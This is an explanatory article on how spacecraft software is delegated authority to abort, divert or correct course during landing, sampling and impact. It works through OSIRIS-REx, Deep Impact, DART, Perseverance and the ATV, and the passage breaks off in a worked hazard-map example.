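# Onboard authority to abort, divert or continue in spacecraft landing, sampling and docking

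## Why these decisions are made on board

Some spacecraft carry software with the authority to abort a landing, sampling attempt or docking, divert to a different spot, or continue, without anyone on Earth approving the choice at the time. Engineers have built this authority into comet and asteroid probes, Mars landers and the cargo vehicles that supply the International Space Station. These are delegated decisions, which the software makes within limits that people set beforehand. "Decision" here means only that a program compares a calculated quantity with a stored number, or a predicted position with a stored map, and fires the thrusters or leaves them off according to the result.

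When NASA's OSIRIS-REx collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, it was too far from Earth for controllers to decide whether to abort the last few metres of its descent. At a height of 5 m, its software checked whether the predicted contact point lay on dangerous ground, and would have sent the spacecraft back up if it did. The spacecraft was descending at 10 cm per second, so contact was about 50 seconds away. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025), by the mission's project manager and principal investigator, puts contact "nearly a minute later". *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (Enos, 2020) gives the distance from Earth as 207 million miles (about 334 million km), which a radio signal took about 18.5 minutes to cross. News of the check therefore reached Earth more than 17 minutes after the spacecraft had touched Bennu, and a reply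 would have arrived about 37 minutes after the check.

### Distance, speed and the radio link

People on the ground can take part in a decision only if

*T* > 2*L* + *H*

where *T* is the time between the event and the last moment at which a response still helps, *L* is the light time, and *H* is the time people need to read the data, agree on what to do and prepare a command. The inequality also takes for granted that the radio link works in both directions throughout. Distance makes *L* large, fast events make *T* small, and a poor link removes the assumption underneath. Missions differ in which of these did most of the work.

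For OSIRIS-REx, distance alone was reason enough to make these decisions on board. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues) describes two burns during the descent, Checkpoint at 125 m above the site and Matchpoint ten minutes later at 50 m. Radio signals took 37 minutes to make the round trip, so controllers could not have responded to a faulty Checkpoint burn before Matchpoint. The descent itself was slow. With an instant link, a controller would have had 50 seconds to respond after the last check, which is tight but plausible.

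NASA's Deep Impact is a more mixed case. In July 2005 the mission released a small spacecraft, the impactor, into the path of comet Tempel 1, while a second spacecraft flew past and took pictures. *Deep Impact Comet Encounter*, by Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek, gives the distance to Earth as 0.894 astronomical units, so a signal took about 7.4 minutes each way. Two hours before impact, the impactor's software took over navigation. JPL, the NASA laboratory that navigated the mission, reported course corrections at 90, 35 and 12.5 minutes before the collision. If the impactor had sent Earth an image at the time of the last correction, the reply would have arrived about two minutes after the collision.

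*H* explains better than distance why the software also had charge of the burn 90 minutes before impact. For the last correction that people designed on the ground, six hours before the impactor's release, the plan was to stop taking in tracking data 11 hours before the burn. Signal travel took only a quarter of an hour, which is short compared with 11 hours. The navigators couldn't simply have done the work earlier, because the medium-resolution camera they relied on first resolved the comet's nucleus, its solid core, 16.5 hours before impact. The view kept improving until the end, and at a closing speed of about 10 km per second, the best information about the target came only shortly before impact.

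The radio link also limited both missions in less obvious ways. OSIRIS-REx had to hold an attitude (its orientation in space) that suited contact with the surface, so it had to use a small antenna to communicate with Earth. Enos quotes Lauretta as expecting 40 bits per second. That comes to 2,000 bits over the 50 seconds between the check and contact, about the length of a short text message, so even a controller with an instant link would have had only a few numbers and no picture. On Deep Impact, the team sent commands for the impactor to the flyby spacecraft as a file, then sent another command to relay the file. During the encounter a transmitter failed at one of the large ground stations, and the team lost some images and nearly 15 minutes of impactor data in the switch to a smaller station. Wissler and colleagues report that all the critical data got through, but the team was lucky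 that the failure came early in the encounter.

A radio signal takes only a fraction of a second to reach the space station, even through a relay satellite in a high orbit, so the case for onboard authority there rests on reaction time and the reliability of the link rather than on distance. When two large objects are a few meters apart, a stuck thruster or a false sensor reading may leave less time than controllers need to notice the problem and agree on a response. A vehicle in low orbit also stays in view of any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so controllers depend on relays that can drop out.

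According to ESA's *ATV* (2010), the European Space Agency's cargo craft, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, had to remain safe after any combination of two malfunctions. Loss of radio contact could presumably be one of the two, and a design that needed a command from the ground to avoid a collision would be unlikely to satisfy the rule. The vehicle therefore carried monitors that could break off the approach on their own. People still had much more say than they did at Bennu. The control center in Toulouse had to give a "go" before each new phase of the flight, and both the center and the station's crew could suspend or veto the docking.

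A Mars landing is at the other extreme, because either distance or speed alone would prevent people on Earth from making these decisions. JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019) describes the camera system built for the Perseverance rover, which had a working life of 25 seconds, starting about 3,960 m above the ground. Mars was roughly 204 million km from Earth on the landing date in February 2021, so a radio signal took about 11 minutes to travel one way.

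| Case | Light time, one way | Time left at the last onboard decision | Could people still intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Impact impactor, 2005 | about 7.4 minutes | 12.5 minutes, at the third course correction | No: a reply would have come about 2 minutes after impact |
| OSIRIS-REx sampling, 2020 | about 18.5 minutes | about 50 seconds, at the 5 m check | No: a reply would have come about 36 minutes after contact |
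| Perseverance landing, 2021 | about 11 minutes | less than the descent from 3,960 m, of which the camera system used 25 seconds | No |
| Automated Transfer Vehicle docking | under 1 second | no fixed moment: the monitors watched the approach as it went on | Yes: control center and crew |

"No" in the last column means that no reply to events could arrive in time. A stop command sent early, on a hunch, could still have taken effect. The last planned human permission for OSIRIS-REx came well before the descent. NASA (2020) recorded the final "go" at 7:29 a.m. Mountain time that day, and collectSPACE (2020) puts contact at about 5:53 p.m. Eastern time, a little over eight hours later.

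### What the software could decide

The narrowest decision delegated to a spacecraft is how to correct its aim. People choose the target, and the software calculates the burns needed to reach it. The success of the whole mission can still depend on these corrections. According to JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005), the Deep Impact impactor would have missed the comet's nucleus with no corrections or with only the first.

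Perseverance's software had the wider power to choose a target. It could divert, which means continuing the landing but steering to a different landing point, in this case up to 600 m away. It chose that point using a hazard map, a stored map made on Earth that marks where landing or contact would be dangerous.

OSIRIS-REx also carried a hazard map, but used it to choose between continuing and aborting. To abort is to end an approach, descent or docking early and move to a safe state; the OSIRIS-REx team called an abort before contact a wave-off. Continuing is also a decision, though it is easy to overlook because no engine fires. Once software has the authority to abort, a check that leaves the thrusters off commits the spacecraft to contact, and nobody can review that result in time either. None of the spacecraft in the table had all of these powers.

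An abort also requires a safe place to retreat to. Bennu's gravity is so weak that a burn of 70 cm per second would carry OSIRIS-REx away from the asteroid after even the worst contact that Berry and colleagues considered. The Automated Transfer Vehicle could retreat to a parking orbit. A lander hanging under a parachute above Mars can't climb back into space and will reach the ground within minutes whatever its software does. Since it can't abort, the only authority worth delegating to it is over where and how it comes down.

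Designers also have to choose a default action for when the decision software returns no valid result. On Deep Impact's flyby spacecraft, for example, the software searched for a sunlit impact site to point the cameras at. If it found none, the cameras kept tracking the center of brightness of the nucleus.

A spacecraft in trouble usually enters safe mode, in which it stops its planned work, protects its power supply and waits for instructions. The Deep Impact team switched this off on the flyby spacecraft two hours before impact, because the spacecraft would not have recovered in time for the encounter. Seven minutes before impact, they disabled every remaining system-level response, leaving only basic hardware protection and computer restarts. Safe mode is a sound default on a long cruise between planets, but during a comet encounter it may protect the spacecraft and still lose the mission,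 because waiting for instructions means missing the comet.

### The navigator's vocabulary

All of these decisions depend on a state estimate, the spacecraft's own calculation of its position, velocity and attitude, with a stated uncertainty. Deep Impact's software, for example, took a picture of the comet every 15 seconds and updated its trajectory estimate every minute. For each picture, it calculated the residual, which is the difference between where the nucleus appeared and where it should have appeared if the current estimate were right. It then adjusted the estimate to minimize the sum of the squared residuals over the last 20 minutes, or 80 pictures.

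The stated uncertainty of an estimate accounts only for errors that the navigators have modeled, so a small uncertainty doesn't by itself prove that the estimate is good. Owen (2006), in *How We Hit That Sucker*, admits that Deep Impact's navigators had good reason to distrust their own solution on the way to the comet. The brightest part of the cloud around a comet lies on the sunward side of the nucleus, which shifted all the observations in the same direction by an unknown amount. Averaging more pictures couldn't remove that shift, but the navigators expected the error to fade as the spacecraft came closer.

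Mission papers usually state uncertainty as 3-sigma, or three standard deviations. When Berry and colleagues compared sampling sites on Bennu, they assumed that the software's final prediction of the contact point would be accurate to within 1.27 m (3-sigma), so one standard deviation was about 42 cm. If errors follow a bell curve, 99.7% fall within three standard deviations along a single line. On a surface, if the errors in the two directions are independent and have the same standard deviation, 1 − e^(−9/2), or 98.9%, fall inside a circle of that radius. About one contact in 90 would then fall outside the circle even if everything worked as modeled.

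At Nightingale, the site the team chose, the spread of possible touchdown points was 8.12 m (3-sigma), more than six times the uncertainty in the final prediction. The software could predict the touchdown point much more accurately than the burns could control it. An abort check near the surface is useful largely because of this gap, since it can catch a bad delivery that nobody could have ruled out in advance.

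Figures like the 8.12 m come from Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates how often each outcome occurs by running many simulations with randomly varied errors. The University of Maryland's *Technology* page for Deep Impact, for example, reports 100 simulated impactor flights, all ending within 200 m of the comet's center of brightness. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and the simulations vary only the errors that someone thought to include.

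A passively safe trajectory avoids collision even if the next engine burn never happens. OSIRIS-REx followed one down to Checkpoint, so if the burn there had failed, the spacecraft would have drifted past Bennu without touching it. After Matchpoint, it was falling freely toward the surface and would reach the asteroid unless its engines fired, so avoiding a dangerous spot required a working abort.

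### Authority over the limits

In these missions, spacecraft had the authority to act, but only people could change the limits on those actions. OSIRIS-REx's software could trigger a wave-off only by comparing a calculated probability of unsafe contact with a preset threshold at which it had to abort. This threshold was configurable, and the team set it. To compare sites, Berry and colleagues derived it from a total probability of unsafe contact of 0.5%, which left a margin against the 1% requirement, and they left the final value to be fixed shortly before the attempt. During the descent, a more uncertain state estimate could change the calculated probability but not the threshold.

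Specific officials were responsible for such numbers. Burns and Lauretta explain that the project manager was accountable for the spacecraft's safety, and that the head of NASA's science directorate also had to agree before rehearsal and sampling could go ahead. No equivalent process ran on board. Decisions were divided between people and software in the same way for Perseverance, whose software could choose a landing point but couldn't redraw the map, and for Deep Impact, whose team loaded alternative imaging sequences in advance in case the comet was brighter or dimmer than predicted.

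Because people still set the limits, human error could affect the final minutes through settings already on board. Wissler and colleagues write that the Deep Impact encounter depended on correct settings for thousands of parameters, any one of which could have compromised the mission if wrong. Software applies an incorrect setting just as it applies a correct one, and by the time the effect was visible on Earth, the signal delay would have made it too late to send a correction.

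## Deep Impact's impactor, which could correct its aim but not abort

On 4 July 2005, Deep Impact's impactor, a spacecraft of about 370 kg, had to hit the nucleus of comet Tempel 1 at just over 10 km per second. The mission's goal was to dig a crater and photograph it, so the impactor had to strike a sunlit spot that the flyby spacecraft could observe for the next 800 seconds. Sunlight fell on the nucleus from the side, so part of the surface facing the impactor was dark.

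Nobody knew the shape of Tempel 1's nucleus in advance. In *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*, finished a month before launch, Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott put its average radius at just over 3 km and warned that it might be irregular. The team therefore tested the navigation software on three families of model comet: a fairly smooth one based on Halley, a two-lobed one based on Borrelly, and a very rugged one based on theories of how comets form.

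The impactor had one computer, one camera and a battery for its 24 hours of free flight. Wissler and colleagues point out that the team could not call off the encounter and try again later. Aborting would have meant missing the comet with the battery about to run out, and the software had no abort option.

### From a picture to a burn

AutoNav, software that JPL had developed for an earlier mission, Deep Space 1, steered the impactor. A copy on the flyby spacecraft kept its cameras pointed at the comet. According to Bhaskaran, a JPL engineer, navigating on board cuts the time between getting new data and updating the course to minutes or even seconds. On the impactor, AutoNav worked through five steps.

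During the last two hours before impact, a stored sequence of commands triggered the camera every 15 seconds. The camera had a field of view of 10 milliradians (about 0.6 degrees) across 1,024 pixels. AutoNav subtracted the camera's background signal from each picture before using it.

**Finding the center of brightness.** The software then calculated the average position of the bright pixels, weighted by their brightness. It ignored every pixel below 35% of the peak brightness to exclude the coma, the cloud of gas and dust around the nucleus. People chose this cutoff as a compromise. In the worst case that Mastrodemos and colleagues considered, a jet of dust would be one sixth as bright as the nucleus, so 35% left a margin of about a factor of two. A higher cutoff would have excluded the coma more safely, but it would also have excluded dim parts of the nucleus and shifted the calculated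 center toward the sunlit edge. In one set of simulations with the Halley-like comet, a 50% cutoff caused the impactor to miss in 0.2% of runs. With a 35% cutoff, it hit an unlit area in a similar share of runs instead of missing.

AutoNav had two ways to find the center of the nucleus in an image. One used only a box of 400 by 400 pixels around the predicted position of the nucleus. The other searched the whole image for separate bright patches and took the largest, so it depended less on a good prediction and was better at rejecting stray marks from cosmic rays. But if shadows split the nucleus into two patches of similar size, a small change in the light could make the calculated center jump from one to the other.

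**Estimating the trajectory.** AutoNav began its minute-by-minute estimates of the impactor's position and velocity 110 minutes before impact. The team chose a 20-minute window of pictures for these estimates. In simulations, windows of 10 to 35 minutes had given similar results, provided that the comet took at least 40 hours to rotate. To turn a position in a picture into a direction in space, AutoNav had to know where the camera was pointing. It took this from the attitude control system, which used a star tracker and gyroscopes. AutoNav didn't check the pointing against stars in the pictures. A slow drift in pointing could therefore look like sideways motion, so the software estimated that drift along with the impactor's position and velocity.

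**Choosing an aim point.** For the first two burns, AutoNav aimed at the center of brightness, the average position of the light from the comet. On an irregularly shaped comet, that point can fall in shadow. Before the last burn, a routine called scene analysis looked for a better target. It treated each pixel on the nucleus as a possible aim point and drew a circle around it, with a radius equal to the 3-sigma error expected in the impact point. A candidate qualified only if enough of its circle, typically 95%, lay on the nucleus. The software ranked the qualifying candidates by most sunlit pixels in the circle, then by fewest pixels off the nucleus, and finally by closeness to where the flyby spacecraft would pass.

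The simulations show how much this step could matter:

| Model nucleus | Lit impacts when aiming at the center of brightness | Lit impacts with scene analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Halley-like | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Borrelly-like, worst case | 90.75% | 99.88% to 99.98% |
| Very rugged | 65% | 97.28% |

Scene analysis cut the failure rate from about one in three to about one in 37 on a rugged comet, but offered little benefit on a smooth one. The result depended on the radius of the circle, which came from Monte Carlo simulation. If the real errors had been larger than the simulated ones, the software would have accepted sites too close to an edge or a shadow.

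**Computing the burn.** AutoNav predicted how far from the aim point the impactor would pass if it made no further burns. Because the comet's gravity is negligible over such a short time, the sideways change in velocity needed is simply

Δ*v* = *m* / *t*

where *m* is the predicted miss distance and *t* is the time left before impact. The attitude control system turned the spacecraft, fired the thrusters and used accelerometers to stop the burn when the measured change in velocity matched the requested one. AutoNav processed no pictures during the burn, since the motion might have blurred them.

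### Limits, defaults and contingency plans

Mastrodemos and colleagues fairly class this as "scripted autonomy". The stored sequence fixed the number of targeting maneuvers at three and set their times. The software decided the direction and size of each burn, but it couldn't add a fourth or delay one to get better pictures.

The 2004 plan put the burns at 100, 35 and 7.5 minutes before impact. *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (Kubitschek, 2005) describes the sequence as flown, with the first burn moved to 90 minutes and the last to 12.5. A later final burn can use sharper pictures, and any error in carrying it out has less time to grow. But dust near the comet could disturb the impactor's attitude, so the designers required the last burn to finish at least six minutes before impact. Moving it to 12.5 minutes widened the margin against dust and saved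 propellant, since the same correction takes a smaller burn if made earlier.

The only limit on burn size that Mastrodemos and colleagues give is the propellant on board, which was enough for a total change of about 25 m/s. That limit would have done little to reduce the effect of a badly wrong calculation. A single burn using all the propellant 90 minutes before impact would have moved the impactor's path by 135 km, and the nucleus was only a few kilometers wide. A tighter cap was possible in principle, but it would have had to allow a burn of at least 5.6 m/s at 90 minutes, because the mission allowed the flyby spacecraft to release the impactor on a path up to 30 km off target.

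The impactor had fallbacks for several possible failures. If scene analysis found no suitable site, the final burn would aim at the center of brightness, as the earlier burns had. Each estimate could use up to 80 pictures, so losing a few would do little harm. The second burn was partly a backup in case the third never happened.

The command sequence could also recover from a fault. Wissler and colleagues describe how the flight software marked each completed command so that it could restart from the last mark after an interruption. Each command had a time window, and once the window closed, the sequence moved on to wait for the next command. If a burn missed its window, the software would presumably have skipped it and relied on the next one, which is sensible because a burn calculated for one moment is the wrong size later.

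If all onboard systems had failed, the impactor would have coasted along its existing path. Whether that was a good default depended on when the failure occurred.

People kept control of other choices until much closer to the encounter. The alternative imaging sequences used exposures half or twice the normal length, and Kubitschek notes that the team could switch to them until three hours before impact. Thirty hours before impact, scientists and engineers met to review the latest observations and voted unanimously to keep the normal exposures.

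Another plan covered a late separation, which Wissler and colleagues put at 10 hours before impact instead of 24. The impactor's first commands were timed from the moment it detected its release, and later ones ran by the clock, so an impactor released late could skip what it had missed and catch up. If the two spacecraft had failed to separate at all, the plan was to carry out the encounter with them still joined and fly both into the comet.

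These plans covered problems that people could recognize hours ahead. None had a person check the impactor's own aim during the last two hours.

### The three burns in flight

The impactor struck at 05:44:34 UTC, according to *The challenges of deep impact autonomous navigation* (Kubitschek, Mastrodemos and colleagues, 2007). *Bullseye*, Space.com's report from that morning, gives the time as about seven and a half minutes later, when light from the collision reached Earth. The impact site was sunlit and visible from the flyby spacecraft. The impactor's last picture, taken 3.7 seconds before impact, showed details as small as 40 cm.

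The flyby spacecraft had also run scene analysis, using its own camera, to predict the impact site. The impactor never sent its chosen site to the flyby spacecraft, and before launch the team expected that the two might sometimes disagree, but they picked the same site. Wissler and colleagues report that the flash appeared within 62 microradians of the center of the high-resolution camera's view, against a requirement of 100.

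In JPL's reconstruction, the impactor would have missed the nucleus to the upper left with no burns, and passed below it with only the first. The second burn put the impactor on course to hit, and the third moved the impact to another part of the surface.

If the impactor changes its sideways velocity by 1 m/s 90 minutes before impact, it has 5,400 seconds left to drift, so the impact point moves by 5.4 km. The same change moves it by 2.1 km when made 35 minutes before impact, and by only 750 m at 12.5 minutes. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the burn sizes that Kubitschek reports. The expected sizes come from the 2004 plan, which had slightly different times for the first and third burns.

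| Burn | Time before impact | Size expected in 2004 | Size flown | Shift in impact point per 1 m/s | Shift from the flown burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 min | about 1 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 5.4 km | 6.9 km |
| Second | 35 min | about 0.11 m/s | 2.26 m/s | 2.1 km | 4.7 km |
| Third | 12.5 min | about 7 m/s for a large change of site | 2.29 m/s | 0.75 km | 1.7 km |

The burn in the second row was 20 times larger in flight than the planners had expected. They thought it would need about 11 cm/s, to correct small errors in how the thrusters had carried out the first burn.

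### Why the first burn alone would have missed

Neither JPL's reconstruction nor Kubitschek's presentation gives a cause, but the burn sizes suggest that the first burn overshot and the second corrected the overshoot. Kubitschek puts the error in the impactor's path at release at about 2.2 km. (Wissler and colleagues give 1 km for the last maneuver before release.) Correcting 2.2 km at 90 minutes before impact takes about 0.4 m/s. The first burn was 1.27 m/s, about three times that, and moved the impact point by 6.9 km. If it pushed in roughly the right direction, it left the impactor headed for a point about 4.7 km on the other side of its aim point. The second burn moved the impact point by 4.7 km.

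Faulty thrusters are an unlikely explanation. The team expected errors of about 4 cm/s in a burn of that size, and the excess was more than 80 cm/s. More likely, the thrusters delivered the burn that AutoNav commanded, but the command was based on a wrong estimate.

The impactor was about 56,000 km from the comet, so a small error in its pictures was enough to misdirect a burn. Each pixel covered about 540 m, and the whole nucleus was only about 12 pixels across. AutoNav had to work out the impactor's sideways velocity from 20 minutes of such pictures. If the nucleus had seemed to shift by two pixels in that time for a reason other than the impactor's motion, the software would have inferred a sideways speed of about 0.9 m/s that didn't exist. A burn to cancel that speed would have moved the impact point by nearly 5 km, about the size of the error that the second burn removed.

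One possible source of the error is drift in the camera's pointing. The attitude system's specification allowed up to 50 microradians per hour (3-sigma), or about 1.7 pixels over 20 minutes. AutoNav tried to estimate and remove this drift, but from far away a slowly turning camera and a spacecraft moving sideways produce almost the same pictures. The comet's rotation could also have shifted the center of brightness. Owen gives a rotation period of 41.85 hours, so a point 3 km from the axis moves at about 12 cm/s. That would account for an error of only about 700 m, though moving shadows can make the apparent motion much faster. Pointing drift seems the more likely source on these figures, but they are not conclusive.

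The same kind of error mattered far less by the third burn, when each pixel covered about 75 m and the impactor had only 12.5 minutes left to drift. A false shift of two pixels would have moved the impact point by less than 200 m.

By JPL's reconstruction, the impactor was not on course to hit after its first burn, though the burn looked like a success to people on Earth. The team had checked out the rest of the spacecraft after release, and the burn showed that the maneuvering thrusters, the last unknown, worked too. Kuyer Patel, the mission's deputy project manager, told Space.com that once the burn had worked, "the confidence just went sky high".

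Judging the software by its error after the first burn would be just as misleading. If the estimates above are right, that burn roughly doubled the impactor's error, from 2.2 km to 4.7 km. Someone who knew this at the time might well have wanted to take control away from AutoNav, but would have had nothing better to replace it with. AutoNav was designed to correct the impactor's aim as the pictures improved, so a fair test has to consider whether the remaining burns could still correct the error.

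Given reasonable estimates for the remaining burns, the impactor could have missed any one of its three burns and still hit the comet. If the first had failed, the second could have corrected the original error with about 1 m/s. If the second had failed, the third would have needed about 6 m/s to remove the 4.7 km error, and the impactor had enough propellant left for more than 20 m/s. Without the third, the impactor would still have hit the nucleus, though perhaps not at a useful spot.

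The first burn turned out to be unnecessary, but the team couldn't have known that when they wrote the sequence. They included it in case the release was inaccurate. If the release had been off by 30 km, the third burn alone would have needed 40 m/s to correct it, more than the tanks could supply. Burning early meant that AutoNav had to act while its view of the comet was still poor.

A limit on burn size wouldn't have caught the error either, because any limit that allowed the 5.6 m/s correction for a bad release would also have allowed a 1.27 m/s burn. Checking AutoNav's predicted course right after the burn wouldn't have helped, because the prediction would have come from the same flawed estimate. New pictures taken closer to the comet revealed the mistake, and the fixed schedule gave the software two more chances to act on them. That was a strength of the design, but it would have helped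 less if the error had come from something that didn't shrink as the impactor got closer, such as a wrong brightness cutoff.

### DART's looser schedule

NASA's DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 to test whether a collision could change an asteroid's orbit. Dimorphos was a harder target than Deep Impact's. It is only about 160 m across and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so the software first had to tell the two apart. DART's navigation program, SMART Nav, took control four hours before impact, compared with two hours for Deep Impact's AutoNav.

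*Double Asteroid Redirection Test*, an early design study by Atchison, Jensenius and colleagues, had proposed a handover only one to three hours before impact. The study also explains why the designers wanted to drop Deep Impact's fixed burn times. They based the steering on proportional navigation, a method from missile guidance. If two objects are on a collision course and neither is accelerating, the direction from one to the other stays constant. The spacecraft therefore fires its thrusters to cancel any turning of the line between itself and its target. This can use more propellant than fully predicting both orbits, but it works better when the target's motion is uncertain. In the study's design, the software chose the number, timing and length of the burns, which people had fixed or bounded in advance for Deep Impact. In flight, DART made its main correction, of about 45 cm/s, when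 Dimorphos grew bright enough to pass a preset threshold.

DART's software had more freedom than the Deep Impact impactor's, even though people were better placed to intervene. DART was only about 11 million km from Earth, and a radio signal took less than 40 seconds each way. A command sent in response to events could still have reached it in the last few minutes, far later than was possible for the impactor. Deciding what to send would have been harder. Atchison and colleagues planned for "limited to no human oversight" after the handover, and for most of the four hours that followed, the camera couldn't make out the target well enough for anyone to steer by it.

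The study also considered what would happen after a miss. On one trajectory, DART could have returned for a second attempt in November 2024, but only with an extra burn of about 466 m/s, and the study left open whether carrying the propellant would be worthwhile. Deep Impact's impactor could not have made a second attempt because it had only a day's worth of battery.

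## Perseverance's choice of a landing point from an approved map

Like Deep Impact's impactor, NASA's Perseverance rover had one attempt and couldn't abort. Its software could only change where the rover came down, which mattered a great deal at its landing site, Jezero Crater on Mars.

Jezero is 45 km wide and once held a lake. Scientists wanted to send the rover to the remains of a river delta there, because mud that settles in still water can preserve traces of microbes. The terrain worried the landing engineers. One of them, Erisa Stilley, described rocks to the southeast, dunes to the southwest and north, and a 250-foot (76 m) cliff at the delta, Gizmodo reported. The dunes were about a meter high, but Air & Space Magazine reports that the team called them "inescapable hazards", because a rover that landed among them might never drive out.

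Earlier missions had avoided such places. Al Chen, who led the landing team, told the magazine that NASA used to want each site "to be a parking lot". The team couldn't find an obstacle-free area near Jezero's delta that was large enough to allow for aiming errors. The planned landing area was an ellipse of 7.7 by 6.6 km, according to the SETI Institute's *Zeroing in on the Target*. It would have been larger if the software had timed the parachute's opening by the vehicle's speed, as on previous missions, instead of by its distance from the target.

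The vehicle's position estimate was too inaccurate for a hazard map to be useful by itself. Tracking stations on Earth measured the vehicle's course precisely until it reached the atmosphere. After that, it relied on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The software added up these measurements to update the position, so small errors accumulated. By the time the heat shield came off, Chen said, the calculated position could be wrong by about 3 km, nearly half the width of the ellipse.

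The mission therefore added Terrain Relative Navigation to the method that had landed the Curiosity rover in 2012. Its two parts were the Lander Vision System, which estimated the vehicle's position on a map, and Safe Target Selection, which chose where to land (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*).

### The Lander Vision System

The Lander Vision System used its own camera and computer only to work out the vehicle's position, by comparing pictures of the ground with a reference map. It didn't look for hazards. The US Geological Survey (USGS) made the map from three pictures taken by the Context Camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, according to USGS's *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation CTX DTM Mosaic* (2020). The orbiter always passes overhead at about 3 p.m. local time. Perseverance was due to land at the same time of day,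 so the shadows in its pictures would match those on the map.

Starting at a height of about 4,200 m, the camera took roughly one picture per second. The software used its estimates of height and attitude to stretch and rotate each picture to the scale and orientation of the map. It then selected patches with a distinctive pattern of light and dark, and slid each one across the map to find where it matched best. The team called these patches landmarks, though they could be any unusual texture, not just a crater or a peak.

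The search had two stages. In the coarse stage, according to JPL's robotics section, the software matched 15 landmarks across three pictures. Each patch was 128 pixels wide, in a search window of 1,024 pixels, on a map with 12 m pixels. A patch was therefore about 1.5 km wide and could move about 5.4 km in any direction from the middle of its window. That is well above the initial position error of 3.2 km given in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (2021) by Andrew Johnson, who led the system's development.

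The fine stage used patches only 15 pixels wide, on a map with 6 m pixels. The software looked for up to 150 landmarks in each picture and needed at least 20. Each patch could slide only about 255 m within its search window, so if the coarse stage had left a much larger error, the fine stage would have searched the wrong part of the map.

A program called an extended Kalman filter combined the matches with the inertial data. Between pictures, it updated its position estimate from the inertial sensors' measurements, which arrived 200 times per second. When a picture produced matches, the filter shifted the estimate toward them, by an amount that depended on the uncertainty of both. Inertial sensors are precise from one second to the next, but their errors build up over minutes, and the matches corrected these errors because they don't drift. Some matches are wrong, so the software discarded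 any that disagreed with the rest.

The designers expected the system to work only under certain conditions, which Johnson's slides list:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tilt of the camera from straight down | under 45° |
| Rotation | under 50° per second |
| Horizontal speed | under 70 m/s |
| Vertical speed | 60 to 115 m/s |
| Slope of the ground | under 15° |
| Height differences in the terrain | under 150 m |
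| Height of the Sun above the horizon | 25° to 55° |

The terrain limits probably come from the matching method. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), a paper on navigation for Mars helicopters, notes that the Lander Vision System assumes flat ground. Seen from an angle, the top of a tall feature appears shifted sideways, which can produce a false position. The 76 m cliff at the delta was within the 150 m limit, but the crater's rim, up to a kilometer high, exceeded it.

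According to Johnson's slides, after ten seconds of pictures under normal conditions, the position error in 99% of cases is at most 40 m, one eightieth of the initial error.

### How hazards became map values

Safe Target Selection used a different map. USGS also made the base for this one, using sharper pictures from the orbiter's HiRISE camera, according to Space.com's *NASA's Mars 2020 Perseverance rover will use some of the best Martian maps ever made*. Scientists at JPL then marked rocks, steep slopes and sand traps as hazards. They could see the larger rocks directly and used models to estimate where smaller ones lay.

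The team used this hazard map to make the Safe Targets Map, which divided the terrain into cells 10 m square and scored each one for danger. Each HiRISE pixel covers about 30 cm, so each score summarized about 1,100 pixels. The team planned to load the map onto the spacecraft before launch. The map covered 20 by 20 km in case wind blew the vehicle well off course, according to Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*.

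What counts as a hazard depends on the vehicle. USGS describes the hazards to avoid as those that exceeded the landing system's safety requirements, so a rock the rover could safely land on didn't need to rule out a map cell. *Optimizing Terrain Mapping and Landing Site Detection for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) points out that HiRISE, which took the pictures used for the map, can't show all the hazards that matter to a small drone.

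The two maps also had to line up. A 20 m offset between the Safe Targets Map and the reference map would have had the same effect as a 20 m position error, even with perfect landmark matching.

The software chose a landing point by comparing the scores of cells stored in the map, so it couldn't choose a point that the map didn't rate. Nothing on board could supply a missing score, because the software used the camera pictures only to find the vehicle's position, and the landing radar measured height and speed. For the same reason, the software couldn't avoid a boulder that was missing from the map.

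Perseverance's landing software could avoid only the hazards that people had found or estimated in advance. JPL called the system "a Neil Armstrong for Mars", after the astronaut who flew past a boulder field to land on the Moon in 1969. The comparison slightly overstates the system's ability, because Armstrong saw the boulders for himself.

### Safe Target Selection

The software made its choice when the back shell, the cover that held the parachute, came off. Planners expected this at a height of about 2,300 m. As Dutta, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*, explain, the software found the safest target on the stored map within the region the vehicle could reach. It then passed that target to the landing system from Curiosity, which flew the vehicle there on its engines. In symbols, the software chose

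*c* = the cell *x* in *R*(*p*) with the lowest value of *h*(*x*)

where *p* is the calculated position, *R*(*p*) is the set of cells within reach of it, and *h*(*x*) is the hazard value of a cell. People fixed *h* before launch. The reachable region depended on the fuel on board and on where the descent had taken the vehicle.

A divert was limited to 600 m. If the reachable region was a circle with that radius, it covered about 1.1 square km and contained about 11,000 cells, but it was less than 3% of the landing ellipse. The method therefore needed a good cell within a few hundred meters of almost anywhere the vehicle might arrive, and people could check this only by studying the whole map in advance.

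### An example with two position errors

Here is a small invented map with 10 m cells, where 1 is safest and 9 is most dangerous. North is at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| **4** | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

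Suppose the vehicle will land on D3 unless it diverts, and has enough fuel to move up to two cells in each direction. The cells in reach are then columns B to F, and the safest is C2. Now suppose that the calculated position is too far east by 10 m or 20 m:

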